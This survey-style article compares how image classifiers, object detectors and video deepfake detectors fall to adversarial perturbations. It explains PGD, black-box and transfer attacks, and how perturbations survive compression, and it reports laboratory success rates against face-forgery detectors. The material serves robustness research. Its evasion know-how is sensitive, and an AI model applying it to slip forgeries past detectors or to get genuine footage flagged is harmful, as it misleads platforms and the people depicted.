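# Adversarial vulnerability of video forgery detectors and object detectors compared with image classifiers

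## What the three kinds of system do and how an attack on them is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err and usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers first studied such changes in image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole image. In papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), a small perturbation switched the model's label while the picture looked the same to people. These papers are the usual starting points, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites both.

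Object detectors draw boxes around the objects in an image and label each box. Driving software uses them to find pedestrians and road signs. Forgery detectors judge whether an image or video is genuine, manipulated or generated. Both kinds of detector often run on video, so an attack may have to work across many frames, whereas an attack on an image classifier needs to work on only one image. How well findings about classifiers apply to detectors depends on how the detectors are built and what each study counts as a successful attack.

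### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is called a gray level. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score as the label.

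Many face forgery detectors are image classifiers that run on one frame at a time. In the typical design, as *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) describes it, face-tracking software finds and crops the face in each frame, and a network receives the crop at a fixed size and labels it real or fake, independently of the other frames. A rule outside the network, such as averaging the scores, then combines the frame results into a verdict on the clip. Other detectors take in several frames at once. The top two entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, judged single frames, while the third-placed entry took seven face crops spaced a fifteenth of a second apart, which is less than half a second of video.

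An object detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must locate objects as well as label them. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, point out that a road sign classifier is of little use by itself, because cameras rarely deliver a picture that consists mostly of a road sign. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, explain that a detector produces many candidate boxes for each image, each with a position, a width and height, a probability that it contains any object (its objectness), and a probability for each class. A confidence threshold then removes low-confidence candidates, and non-maximum suppression removes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-confidence box. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose promising regions and then refine and label them; others, such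 as YOLO and SSD, predict boxes and labels in a single pass.

To make the detector miss an object (a hiding attack), an attacker has to push all the candidate boxes that cover it below the threshold. If only the strongest box is weakened, an overlapping candidate that non-maximum suppression would have removed can take its place. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there, needs only one candidate to rise above the threshold. Lu and colleagues gave two further reasons to expect attacks on detectors to be difficult, and called it surprising that they worked at all. Detectors resize image regions or their internal features before labelling them, which might break up a finely tuned pattern, and in a single-pass detector pixels outside a box can influence the label inside it.

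### The attacker's problem and projected gradient descent

The standard formulation, as given by Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, starts from the loss, the number that a model's training tries to make small and that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that

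maximises L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Researchers often write it as a fraction, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight gray levels. The budget does not restrict how many pixels change, and the attacker normally changes nearly all of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for x′. It runs as follows:

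1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value this tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Ignore the size of each gradient entry and keep its sign. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever the total change since the start exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
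5. Return to step 2 with the altered image, until the label changes or the steps run out.

A toy forgery detector takes four pixels, multiplies their gray levels by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 respectively, adds the results, and outputs "fake" if the sum is above zero. The attacker wants the detector to label a fake frame "real", has a budget of four gray levels, and moves three levels per step.

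| | Pixel values | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 120, 90, 60, 100 | 5.0 | fake |
| After step one | 117, 93, 57, 103 | 0.8 | fake |
| After step two, before projection | 114, 96, 54, 106 | −3.4 | real |
| After step two, with projection | 116, 94, 56, 104 | −0.6 | real |

The attack lowers pixels with positive weights and raises pixels with negative weights, so every change lowers the score. Changing all four pixels by one gray level lowers the score by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4. Changing them by four levels lowers it by 5.6 (the attack's reach), slightly more than the 5.0 between the frame's score and the threshold (its margin). With a budget of three levels, the attack would fail because the score would drop by only 4.2 and remain 0.8 above the threshold.

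Tiny changes are so effective on real images because those images have far more pixels. Suppose all 150,528 weights of a linear classifier have a size of 0.001. Changing every input value by one gray level, each in a chosen direction, then moves the score by about 150. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by about 0.4, because most of the small effects cancel out.

The attack takes many small steps because the gradient of a deep network changes as the image changes. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so one large step followed by projection would be enough. Lu and colleagues found that large steps stalled their search on Faster R-CNN. They attributed this to the network's structure, which makes it behave like a linear function only within very small regions, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves farther away. Huang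 and colleagues use a common setting for small images, with a budget of eight gray levels and ten steps of two levels each. A pixel can reach its limit after four steps, and the other six leave room for a change of direction.

The procedure for attacking an image classifier also applies to a forgery detector that judges single frames, with only the number of labels changed. An attacker can use it for evasion, altering a fake so that it passes as real, or for framing, altering real footage so that the detector flags it as fake. Chow and colleagues' attack on object detectors takes the same signed steps and makes the same projection, but its loss scores objectness, box position and class for all the candidates together. Their claim that attack techniques for image classifiers are not applicable to object detectors therefore seems too strong.

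### What the attacker knows

PGD as described needs a white-box attacker, someone who knows the model's design and parameters and can compute its gradients. Tests of defences tend to assume such an attacker because this is the worst case for whoever runs the model.

A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs and has to estimate the gradient by trial. Hussain and colleagues added random noise to copies of a frame, sent them to the forgery detector, and averaged the noise patterns, weighted by the detector's outputs, to estimate roughly the direction in which the score for "real" rises. They used 20 copies per step and at most 100 steps, or up to 2,000 queries per frame, which would come to as many as 600,000 for ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Their black-box attacker still knew the face tracker and the layout of the pipeline, and received exact probabilities from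 the detector. Since queries take time and may draw attention, studies such as *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compare attacks by how often they succeed within a set number of queries. The limit on pixel changes in that study's ImageNet test was 0.05 of the pixel range, almost 13 gray levels.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and relies on the two models sharing weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a typical test design, in which ordinary and hardened classifiers each serve as surrogate and as target, with a perturbation budget of 16 gray levels. Object detectors may also be vulnerable through their backbone, the part that extracts features. Many detectors reuse a popular image-classification network as their backbone, and Chow and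 colleagues expect an attack that corrupts its features to work on other detectors with the same backbone.

### How well image classifiers resist

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack at a stated budget. Most researchers now measure it with AutoAttack, which the *RobustBench* leaderboard paper by Francesco Croce and colleagues describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without special training below 10% accuracy, so the researchers chose a milder test for their main results.

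Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. The developer attacks the images at every training step, usually with PGD, and trains the model to label the attacked versions correctly. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness or on an optimisation loop when the model runs, because attackers who adapt to such defences frequently break them. RobustBench is therefore in effect a ranking of adversarial training methods.

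The table gives the leading results. Those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, come from separate RobustBench leaderboards. The figure for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed 186 leaderboard models.

| Test set and model | Budget (gray levels) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Year of model |
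|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, best | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-100, best | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, best | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 2024 |

A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 reaches 44.04% on CIFAR-10, so six years of work added about 30 percentage points. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, which means the figures were still the leaderboard's best in mid-2026. Making a model resistant also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the robust models in his survey are on average 8.5 points less accurate on such images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

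These numbers are upper bounds, since a better attack can only lower them. One CIFAR-10 model with an add-on called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack aimed at the add-on, which moved it from first place to second. The ImageNet leader uses the same add-on, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack, so it may be slightly too high. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the best of four robust ImageNet classifiers at the same budget, but they used a sample of 1,000 images, so chance could shift the result by three points either way. The evidence supports only a rough figure of about 60% at four gray levels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a higher value, 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images. The leaderboard is safer for comparisons because all its entries are tested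 with the same budget and attack.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack and its budget, and a robustness figure is close to meaningless without the budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a budget of eight gray levels. In *Defense That Attacks*, an adversarially trained classifier labelled 63.5% of images correctly without attack, 48.0% at a budget of one gray level, 13.3% at four and 8.1% at five.

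### Measures of success

Studies of attacks most often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked items on which the attack succeeds, but they count different items. Hussain and colleagues count frames that the forgery detector labels real. Chow and colleagues count objects, which for a hiding attack are those that the detector found in the clean image but that no box covers in the attacked one. Image studies often count only pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which can change the result substantially. For example, the best classifier in the paper by Reznik and colleagues falls from 79.7% to 62.3% accuracy under attack. It gets 37.7% of all images wrong, but the attack succeeds on only 22% of the images that it had labelled correctly.

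Forgery detectors give each clip a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine clips flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn fake scores higher than a randomly drawn genuine clip, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. A strong attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by making altered fakes usually score lower than genuine clips.

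AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to practice. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of genuine clips, then measures the share of fakes it flags. The false-alarm rate has to be low because most footage is genuine. Even at 1%, a platform that screens a million genuine clips a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

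Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well an object detector gets both boxes and labels right. The tester takes one class at a time, ranks all the boxes of that class by confidence, and goes down the list. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of the class by enough, often half of the area the two cover together. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

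For example, on a test set with two stop signs, a detector might return three boxes, with confidences of 0.9 (correct), 0.7 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct). Precision is 1 at the first sign and two thirds at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. A hiding attack that removes the last box lowers average precision to about 0.5, and its success rate is 50% because it hides one of the two signs. An appearing attack could instead add a hundred false stop signs, all with confidences just below 0.6. Average precision would stay at 0.83 because the false boxes rank below the last real sign, but a car that acted on them would brake where there was no stop sign.

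AUC can similarly stay high when a detector fails. If genuine clips score between 0.1 and 0.3 and an attack lowers every fake from 0.9 to 0.4, the fakes still rank above all the genuine clips and the AUC remains 1. But a product that flags clips scoring above 0.5 would miss every fake, so the attack success rate would be 100%. Whether a clip is flagged also depends on how the software combines the results for individual frames. If an attack succeeds on 90% of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip, the detector still classifies 30 of them as fake. Software that goes by the majority of frames would pass the clip, while software that raises an alarm at 20 suspicious frames would catch it.

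A 95% success rate on frames, for example, therefore cannot be compared directly with a fall in mAP from 80% to 10%. The two figures count different things and differ in whether they include errors made without any attack, and the studies behind them may also differ in attack budget and in what the attacker knows. Comparing forgery detectors, object detectors and classifiers can show whether each fails under a small, well-chosen change, but it can rank them by vulnerability only where a study has attacked them under matched conditions.

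### What a video file keeps

Video usually passes through a codec, software that compresses it and restores it for viewing, between the attacker's computer and the detector. The simplest kind, MJPEG, stores every frame as a separate JPEG picture. H.264, the common codec for mp4 files, stores a complete picture only now and then. For the frames in between, it mostly stores how blocks of pixels have moved, plus a correction for the remaining differences. Both codecs then describe each small block as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, and round the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Weak patterns round to zero and are lost, and the finest patterns are usually weak. In H.264, a quantisation factor sets how coarse the rounding is. FaceForensics++, a standard collection of face forgeries, uses 23 for its high-quality videos and 40 for its low-quality ones. Huang and colleagues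 note that vision models are often sensitive to this fine detail, so compression may remove much of a perturbation before the frame reaches the detector. An attacker can prepare for this loss with expectation over transformation, which means optimising the perturbation for its average effect over many random changes such as blur and rescaling.

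## What theory says about attacks that must hold over many frames

How hard a video is to attack depends largely on when the attacker must choose the perturbation. Both of the following attacks must persist across frames, but someone who alters a finished file can work on every frame for as long as they like, while someone who sticks a printed pattern to a road sign must choose a single design before passing cameras record any frames.

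### Edited files, printed objects and live streams

An attacker who edits a video file has all the frames in advance and can compute a separate perturbation for each. Hussain and colleagues attack forgery detectors by perturbing the cropped face in one frame, putting it back in place and moving on to the next. The perturbations in consecutive frames need not resemble each other. The attack becomes harder when a platform later re-encodes the upload, because the codec rounds away part of the perturbation.

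A printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it changes, so one design has to work in all of these views, or at least in enough of them. As a car approaches a sign, for example, a pattern on the sign grows in the image, tilts, blurs and passes through shadow. According to *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021), earlier studies found that carefully designed flat patterns failed to fool classifiers in the physical world when the viewpoint, light or camera noise changed.

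In a live stream at 30 frames per second, such as a video call with a swapped face, frames are 33 milliseconds apart. An attacker who cannot run a gradient search in that time has to prepare a universal perturbation in advance, one that works on many inputs, including inputs the attacker has not seen. The pattern can stay fixed to the pixel grid while the face beneath it moves. By contrast, an attacker who uses a printed object knows what lies under the pattern, but not where in the frame it will appear or at what size.

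At equal budgets, the editor of a file is never worse off than the other two attackers. Write Lₖ(δ) for the loss on frame k after the attacker adds the perturbation δ. Then

max over one shared δ of Σₖ Lₖ(δ) ≤ Σₖ max over a separate δₖ of Lₖ(δₖ),

because the editor is free to use the same perturbation everywhere. Budgets are seldom equal, though. An adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area, may change its pixels by any amount, so the inequality does not make printed attacks weaker in practice.

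### All frames, or any frame

If a forgery detector flags a video whenever at least one frame looks fake, an attacker who wants a fake video to pass must fool the detector on every frame, while an attacker who wants a real video flagged must fool it on only one. If an attack succeeds on each frame independently with probability p, it succeeds on all n frames with probability pⁿ and on at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

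Over 60 frames, or two seconds of video, an attack with a 98% chance of success per frame succeeds on about 30% of clips under the all-frames rule. At 90% per frame, it succeeds on about 0.2%. To succeed on 95% of clips, the attacker needs about 99.9% per frame. Under the any-frame rule, 5% per frame is enough to succeed on about 95% of clips. A majority rule lies between these two, with success rising sharply from less than 5% of clips at 40% per frame to more than 90% at 60% per frame.

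*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studies a tracker, software that links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. The tracker drops an object only after 60 frames without a detection. The paper puts the success rate an attack needs at over 98.3%, or 59/60. This is a count of frames, not a per-frame probability, so exceeding 59/60 means succeeding in all 60 frames. An attack with an independent 59/60 chance of success in each frame would get through a given stretch of 60 only 36% of the time. A longer drive helps the attacker, who needs just one unbroken run of 60. Over 120 frames, a 98% success rate per frame produces such a run 65% of the time, and a 90% rate does so 1.3% of the time.

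These formulas suit an attacker who cannot check the result, but someone editing a video file often can. If PGD fails on two frames of 60 and the attacker has a copy of the detector, they can rerun it on those two with more steps before releasing the clip. Success depends on chance again when the attacker does not know the target model or cannot predict how a platform will re-encode the file.

### Neighbouring frames fail together

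The weak assumption in this calculation is that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene in nearly the same light, so the detector usually gives them similar scores. If a reflection spoils the attack in one frame, it will probably spoil the next few. A crude model of this treats the 60 frames as six independent blocks of ten, with the attack succeeding or failing in all ten frames of a block together.

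| Rule and chance per frame | Independent frames | Six blocks of ten | All frames alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 frames, 98% | 30% | 89% | 98% |
| All 60 frames, 90% | 0.2% | 53% | 90% |
| At least one frame, 5% | 95% | 26% | 5% |

Correlation of this kind moves the probability of success under both rules closer to the per-frame rate, p. An attack that must succeed on every frame has a far higher chance of success than pⁿ, while an attack that needs to succeed on only one frame has a lower chance than it would if the frames were independent.

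The effect is different when the attack fails at the same place every time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give an example in which the attack fails on every frame in one stretch of road before a sign and succeeds on every frame in another, for an average success rate of 50%. Some cars remember a sign once they have detected it, so a hiding attack has to succeed in both stretches and an appearing attack in only one. The hiding attack therefore succeeds on 0% of drives and the appearing attack on 100%. Similarly, an attack with an average success rate of 98% per frame could succeed on every frame in anywhere from 0% to 98% of drives, depending on how its failures are distributed.

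Wang and colleagues also prove that the appearing attack does at least as well as the hiding attack in a car with such a memory, if both have the same success rate on each stretch. The hiding attack must succeed on every stretch, so its overall chance is the product of the individual chances, which cannot exceed the smallest of them. The appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so its overall chance is at least the largest of them. With five stretches at 50% each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

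Their formula multiplies the success rates of successive stretches as if they were independent, and the result depends heavily on how long each stretch is. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. If the car must detect a sign for a full second to remember it, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate per stretch succeeds about 75% of the time over that distance. If the car needs only a twentieth of a second, which is one frame of the 20-frame-per-second camera they assume, the formula gives less than 0.5%. Independence is least plausible between neighbouring frames, so the lower figure probably understates the attacker's chances.

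### Averaging the frame scores

Averaging scores over frames reduces random errors because many of them cancel. The average of 60 independent errors is typically almost eight times smaller than a single one. An attacker's changes do not cancel, because the attacker pushes every frame's score in the same direction. If the perturbation lowers the score of frame k by rₖ, the average of n frames falls by (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n. When every frame score falls by 3, the average also falls by 3, regardless of the clip's length.

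Averaging can even make evasion easier. Suppose three frames of a fake score 2, 3 and 7 points above the threshold, and the attack can lower each score by 5. The third frame would still be 2 points above the threshold and would set off an any-frame alarm. But the average would fall from 4 points above the threshold to 1 point below it, so the clip would pass as real.

An attacker who can alter only some of the frames is in a weaker position. Suppose a detector scores each frame from 0 to 1, averages the scores of 11 frames and flags the clip if the average is 0.5 or more. If a fake scores 0.9 on every frame, changing three frames can lower the average only to 0.65, however strongly they are altered. Changing five could lower it to 0.49. The protection depends on the clip's original scores, since a fake that scores 0.6 on every frame could be brought down to 0.44 by changing three. It also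 depends on the scores having a lower limit. Without one, a single frame at −100 outweighs ten frames at +2.

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built a detector of generated video that has such a limit. It converts each of 11 frames into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the frame, and scales every embedding to length one. It then averages them, scales the average to length one and computes a score from the result. Each embedding keeps the same length and a weight of one eleventh, however strongly an attacker alters the frame. If an attacker alters three frames and the other eight share one embedding, the average can turn by at most 22 degrees, the angle whose sine is 3/8. An attacker who controlled all 11 embeddings could turn it in any direction.

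In their test, PGD on three frames evaded the detector on 5% of 39 clips at a budget of 16 gray levels and on 8% at 32. PGD on all the frames evaded it on 97% and 100%, respectively. Since the detector and budgets were the same, the three-frame attack usually failed because it changed too few frames, not because the encoder could withstand changes of that size.

### Margin and reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues state a general condition for when a clip keeps its label. Their detector gives a clip x the score s(x) and flags it if s(x) is at least the threshold τ. For whole clips, the margin from the toy example with four pixels becomes s(x) − τ for a fake and τ − s(x) for a genuine clip. The reach becomes the farthest that any permitted change can move the score towards the threshold. For a fake it is

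r(x, ε) = max [s(x) − s(x′)], over all clips x′ that differ from x by at most ε gray levels in every pixel value.

A clip keeps its label under every permitted change when its margin exceeds the attack's reach. The worst permitted version of a fake has the score s(x) − r(x, ε), which is at least τ exactly when the margin, s(x) − τ, is at least the reach, r(x, ε). If the margin equals the reach, a fake stays flagged but the attack can get a genuine clip flagged, because the detector flags clips that score exactly τ.

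The condition nearly restates what the threshold does, and it holds for any detector that produces a score. It is useful because it separates two causes of failure. A clip may lie near the threshold, or the detector's score may move a lot when pixels change slightly. The condition also covers detectors that average frame scores. If the attacker can change every frame, the clip's reach is the mean of the single-frame reaches. If the attacker can change only three of 11 frames, the clip's reach is the sum of those three reaches divided by 11.

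The following numbers are invented. The threshold is 2.0, and the reach grows in proportion to the budget.

| Clip | Score | Margin | Reach at 1 gray level | Reach at 4 gray levels | Budget at which margin equals reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, far from the threshold | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Fake, near the threshold | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Fake, judged by a fragile detector | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.75 |
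| Genuine clip | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.75 |

After a change of four gray levels, only the fake far from the threshold is still labeled fake. The fragile detector gives its fake the same score and margin, but a change of one gray level, the smallest possible, is enough to hide it. Measuring accuracy on unaltered clips would not reveal this difference.

The last column relies on the reach growing linearly with the budget. This is exact for a linear detector, at least until pixel values hit 0 or 255, but for a deep network it is only an empirical finding. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove only that the reach never shrinks as the budget grows, since a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. In their measurements on detectors that share one attack-resistant encoder, the reach at four gray levels was typically 3.8 to 4.4 times the reach at one. The reach cannot keep growing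 at that rate, because two embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart.

The true reach is also hard to measure. PGD may miss the most harmful version of a clip, so it gives only a lower bound.

### Expectation over transformation

A codec or a camera changes the attacker's pixels before the detector receives them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation to deal with such changes. In the notation used so far, the attacker looks for

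δ* = argmax E_{t∼T} [F_y(t(x + δ))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here x is the original image, δ is the perturbation, and t is one transformation, such as a particular blur or shift, so the model receives t(x + δ). T is the probability distribution of the transformations the attacker expects, and t is drawn from it. F_y is the probability the model gives to y, the label the attacker wants, which is "real" in the case of evasion. E is the average of this probability over T, and argmax gives the δ that makes the average largest.

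The attacker cannot try every transformation, so at each step they draw a sample from T, compute the loss for each draw and follow the gradient of the mean loss. Hussain and colleagues draw blurs, random noise, shifts, and shrinking followed by enlargement. These substitute for a codec because gradients pass through them, whereas a codec's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If the attacker knows exactly how a platform will re-encode the file, the average has only one term. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this case with a gradient-free search that scores each candidate clip after a fixed re-encoding.

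Athalye and colleagues include rendering a solid object from a chosen viewpoint as part of the transformation t. They made physical objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints. For a live stream, the attacker can average over example frames as well as transformations, which yields a universal perturbation if the coming frames resemble the examples.

A small calculation shows what the averaging achieves and where it can mislead. The toy forgery detector from the PGD example has weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and the attacker again has a budget of four gray levels. This time the fake scores 1.0 above the threshold. Half the time, the perturbation lands one pixel to the right, so the first pixel is unchanged and the perturbation's last value is lost. For simplicity, the fake's score without the perturbation is the same in both cases.

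| Perturbation | Change in score, no shift | Change in score, shifted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, +4, −4, +4: strongest without a shift | −5.6 | +3.6 | −1.0 |
| −4, +4, +4, +4: best average | −4.0 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| −4, −4, +4, +4: works in both cases | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

The perturbation that is strongest without a shift makes the fake look more fake when the shift occurs. The one with the best average does this much less, but it still fails there, because its large gain without the shift outweighs its small loss under the shift. An attacker who must succeed in every frame would want the perturbation that works in both cases, although its average is lower.

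Hussain and colleagues use a loss that corrects for this. The loss is the lead of the raw score for "fake" over the raw score for "real", or zero if "real" is ahead, so a large success in one case cannot make up for failure in another. If the 1.0 in the example is that lead, the perturbation with the best average has a mean loss of 0.7, while the one that works in both cases has a loss of zero. The method still does not guarantee success on transformations outside T, or on those in T that were not sampled.

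These formulas do not supply values for real detectors, so the reach per gray level and the range of budgets over which reach grows linearly must be measured by attacking actual models. A study has to record the sequence of successes and failures over whole clips or drives to find out how often an attack defeats an all-frames or any-frame rule, because the average success rate per frame barely constrains the answer. Experiments are also needed to test whether a perturbation computed over a mixture of blurs and shifts still works with a real codec or a moving camera, preferably under conditions that the attacker did not use to compute it.

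## Laboratory attacks on face-forgery detectors

Hussain and colleagues tested whether perturbations optimised over blurs and shifts survive real video compression. They released the study in 2020 and presented it at a computer-vision conference in 2021. Later studies of video forgery detectors build on it.

The attacks targeted two detectors that classify one face crop at a time. XceptionNet is a general image-classification network trained to recognise forgeries, and MesoNet is a compact network designed for the task. The fakes came from the FaceForensics++ test set, with 70 videos for each of four forgery methods. DeepFakes and FaceSwap put one person's face on another, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the person and change the expression.

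### Attacked frames after compression

The attack changed pixel values in steps of one gray level, up to a limit of 16 levels, and stopped when the detector labelled the frame real or after 100 steps. The researchers then saved the frames either uncompressed or as JPEG images (MJPEG) and counted the share that the detector labelled real. In the table, "averaged" marks the version optimised over random transformations, and the mean change is the largest change to any pixel value in a frame, averaged over frames. The last four rows are for a network that takes seven frames at once, where success is the share of seven-frame sequences labelled real.

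| Detector | Attack | Mean change (gray levels) | Success, uncompressed | Success, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | White-box, plain | 1.0 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| XceptionNet | White-box, averaged | 3.3 | 99.91% | 98.23% |
| XceptionNet | Black-box, plain | 11.5 | 94.73% | 63.69% |
| XceptionNet | Black-box, averaged | 12.0 | 96.19% | 83.94% |
| MesoNet | White-box, plain | 1.8 | 98.15% | 92.72% |
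| MesoNet | White-box, averaged | 6.4 | 99.67% | 99.50% |
| MesoNet | Black-box, plain | 16 | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| MesoNet | Black-box, averaged | 13.5 | 86.43% | 78.33% |
| Seven-frame network | White-box, plain | 9.4 | 100% | 77.67% |
| Seven-frame network | White-box, averaged | 15.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Seven-frame network | Black-box, plain | 15.6 | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| Seven-frame network | Black-box, averaged | 15.8 | 88.21% | 51.02% |

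The plain white-box attack on XceptionNet needed a mean change of about one gray level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. JPEG compression then undid the attack on about four frames in ten. After compression, the attack still worked on 95% of NeuralTextures frames but on only 43% of DeepFakes and FaceSwap frames. Even without an attack, XceptionNet is least accurate on NeuralTextures (92%, against about 97% for the others), so its decision margins on those frames are probably smaller.

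The averaged attack drew 12 random transformations, such as blurs and shifts, at every step. It still fooled XceptionNet on 98.23% of frames after compression, but its perturbations were three times as large as the plain attack's. When both attacks were limited to a mean change of about two gray levels, the plain attack succeeded on 74.69% of compressed frames and the averaged attack on 84.96%. Doubling the size of the perturbation had raised the plain attack's success by 16 percentage points, and averaging added another 10, so averaging helps against a real codec, but a larger perturbation helps at least as much.

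The team also saved videos altered by the averaged white-box attack as H.264. Under heavy compression (a quantisation factor of 40), the attack still succeeded on 80.39% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.50% against MesoNet, although the team had not tuned it for H.264. The detectors might have classified some of those frames as real without an attack, because heavy compression can also remove traces of forgery. The paper gives accuracies for unattacked video only under light compression.

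All the success rates in the table count every fake frame labelled real, including those the detector would have missed without an attack. This matters little for XceptionNet, but MesoNet's accuracy on the same collection is only 77% to 90%, so ordinary errors may account for a noticeable part of the black-box attack's 86% success rate against it.

Some averages in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. For example, the text gives 97.04% for the plain black-box attack on uncompressed XceptionNet frames, while the table gives 94.73%, which is the mean of its four rows.

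The black-box attack took an average of 985 queries per frame in its plain version and 2,153 in its averaged version. For ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, that is roughly 300,000 and 650,000 queries. A platform could stop an attacker long before that by limiting queries, or could report only a verdict instead of exact scores.

### A detector that takes in seven frames

The seven-frame network, the third-placed entry in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, applies its filters across time as well as the image, so it can use changes between frames as evidence. Without an attack, it correctly labelled 91.74% of sequences from the contest's 200 fake validation videos.

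The detector that classifies sequences of frames was harder to fool than the single-frame detectors. The plain white-box attack needed a mean change of 0.037 of the pixel range, compared with 0.004 for XceptionNet. The plain black-box attack succeeded on only 24.43% of sequences after compression, and the network missed about 8% of sequences even without an attack. But the averaged white-box attack succeeded on every sequence, with or without compression.

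The difference cannot be attributed entirely to temporal modelling, because Hussain and colleagues also changed the dataset, and the two networks differ in architecture and training. The black-box attack's gradient estimate is also noisier for the same number of queries, because seven frames contain seven times as many pixel values as one.

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) partly controls for the dataset. It reports white-box attacks on four single-frame detectors from the contest's top three teams, using 200 videos from the same validation set. The attacks required mean changes of about 1.3 to 3.3 gray levels. The largest was for a detector from NTech Lab, whose seven-frame network required 9.4. The dataset alone therefore probably does not explain the gap, although the two studies used different stopping rules and Neekhara and colleagues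 included genuine videos.

They also counted success per video instead of per frame, and excluded videos that the detector had misjudged before the attack. By this stricter measure, the white-box attack succeeded on 100% of videos against all four detectors, in a test of both evasion and framing. Even before the attack, the detectors' AUC on the contest's test set was only about 0.72.

### Attacks computed on a different detector

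Neekhara and colleagues focused mainly on transfer attacks, for which any published detector can serve as the surrogate. Detectors find, crop and rescale faces differently, and any of these steps can make a perturbation ineffective. To account for this, the researchers again used expectation over transformation, with shifts, rescaling and noise.

For each detector, they also computed two universal perturbations from 100 separate training videos, one for evasion and one for framing. They stretched the perturbation to fit each face crop. The table gives the mean success rate on the three detectors that the attacker did not use.

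| Perturbation computed on | Plain | Averaged over transformations | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, by Selim Seferbekov | 51.7% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
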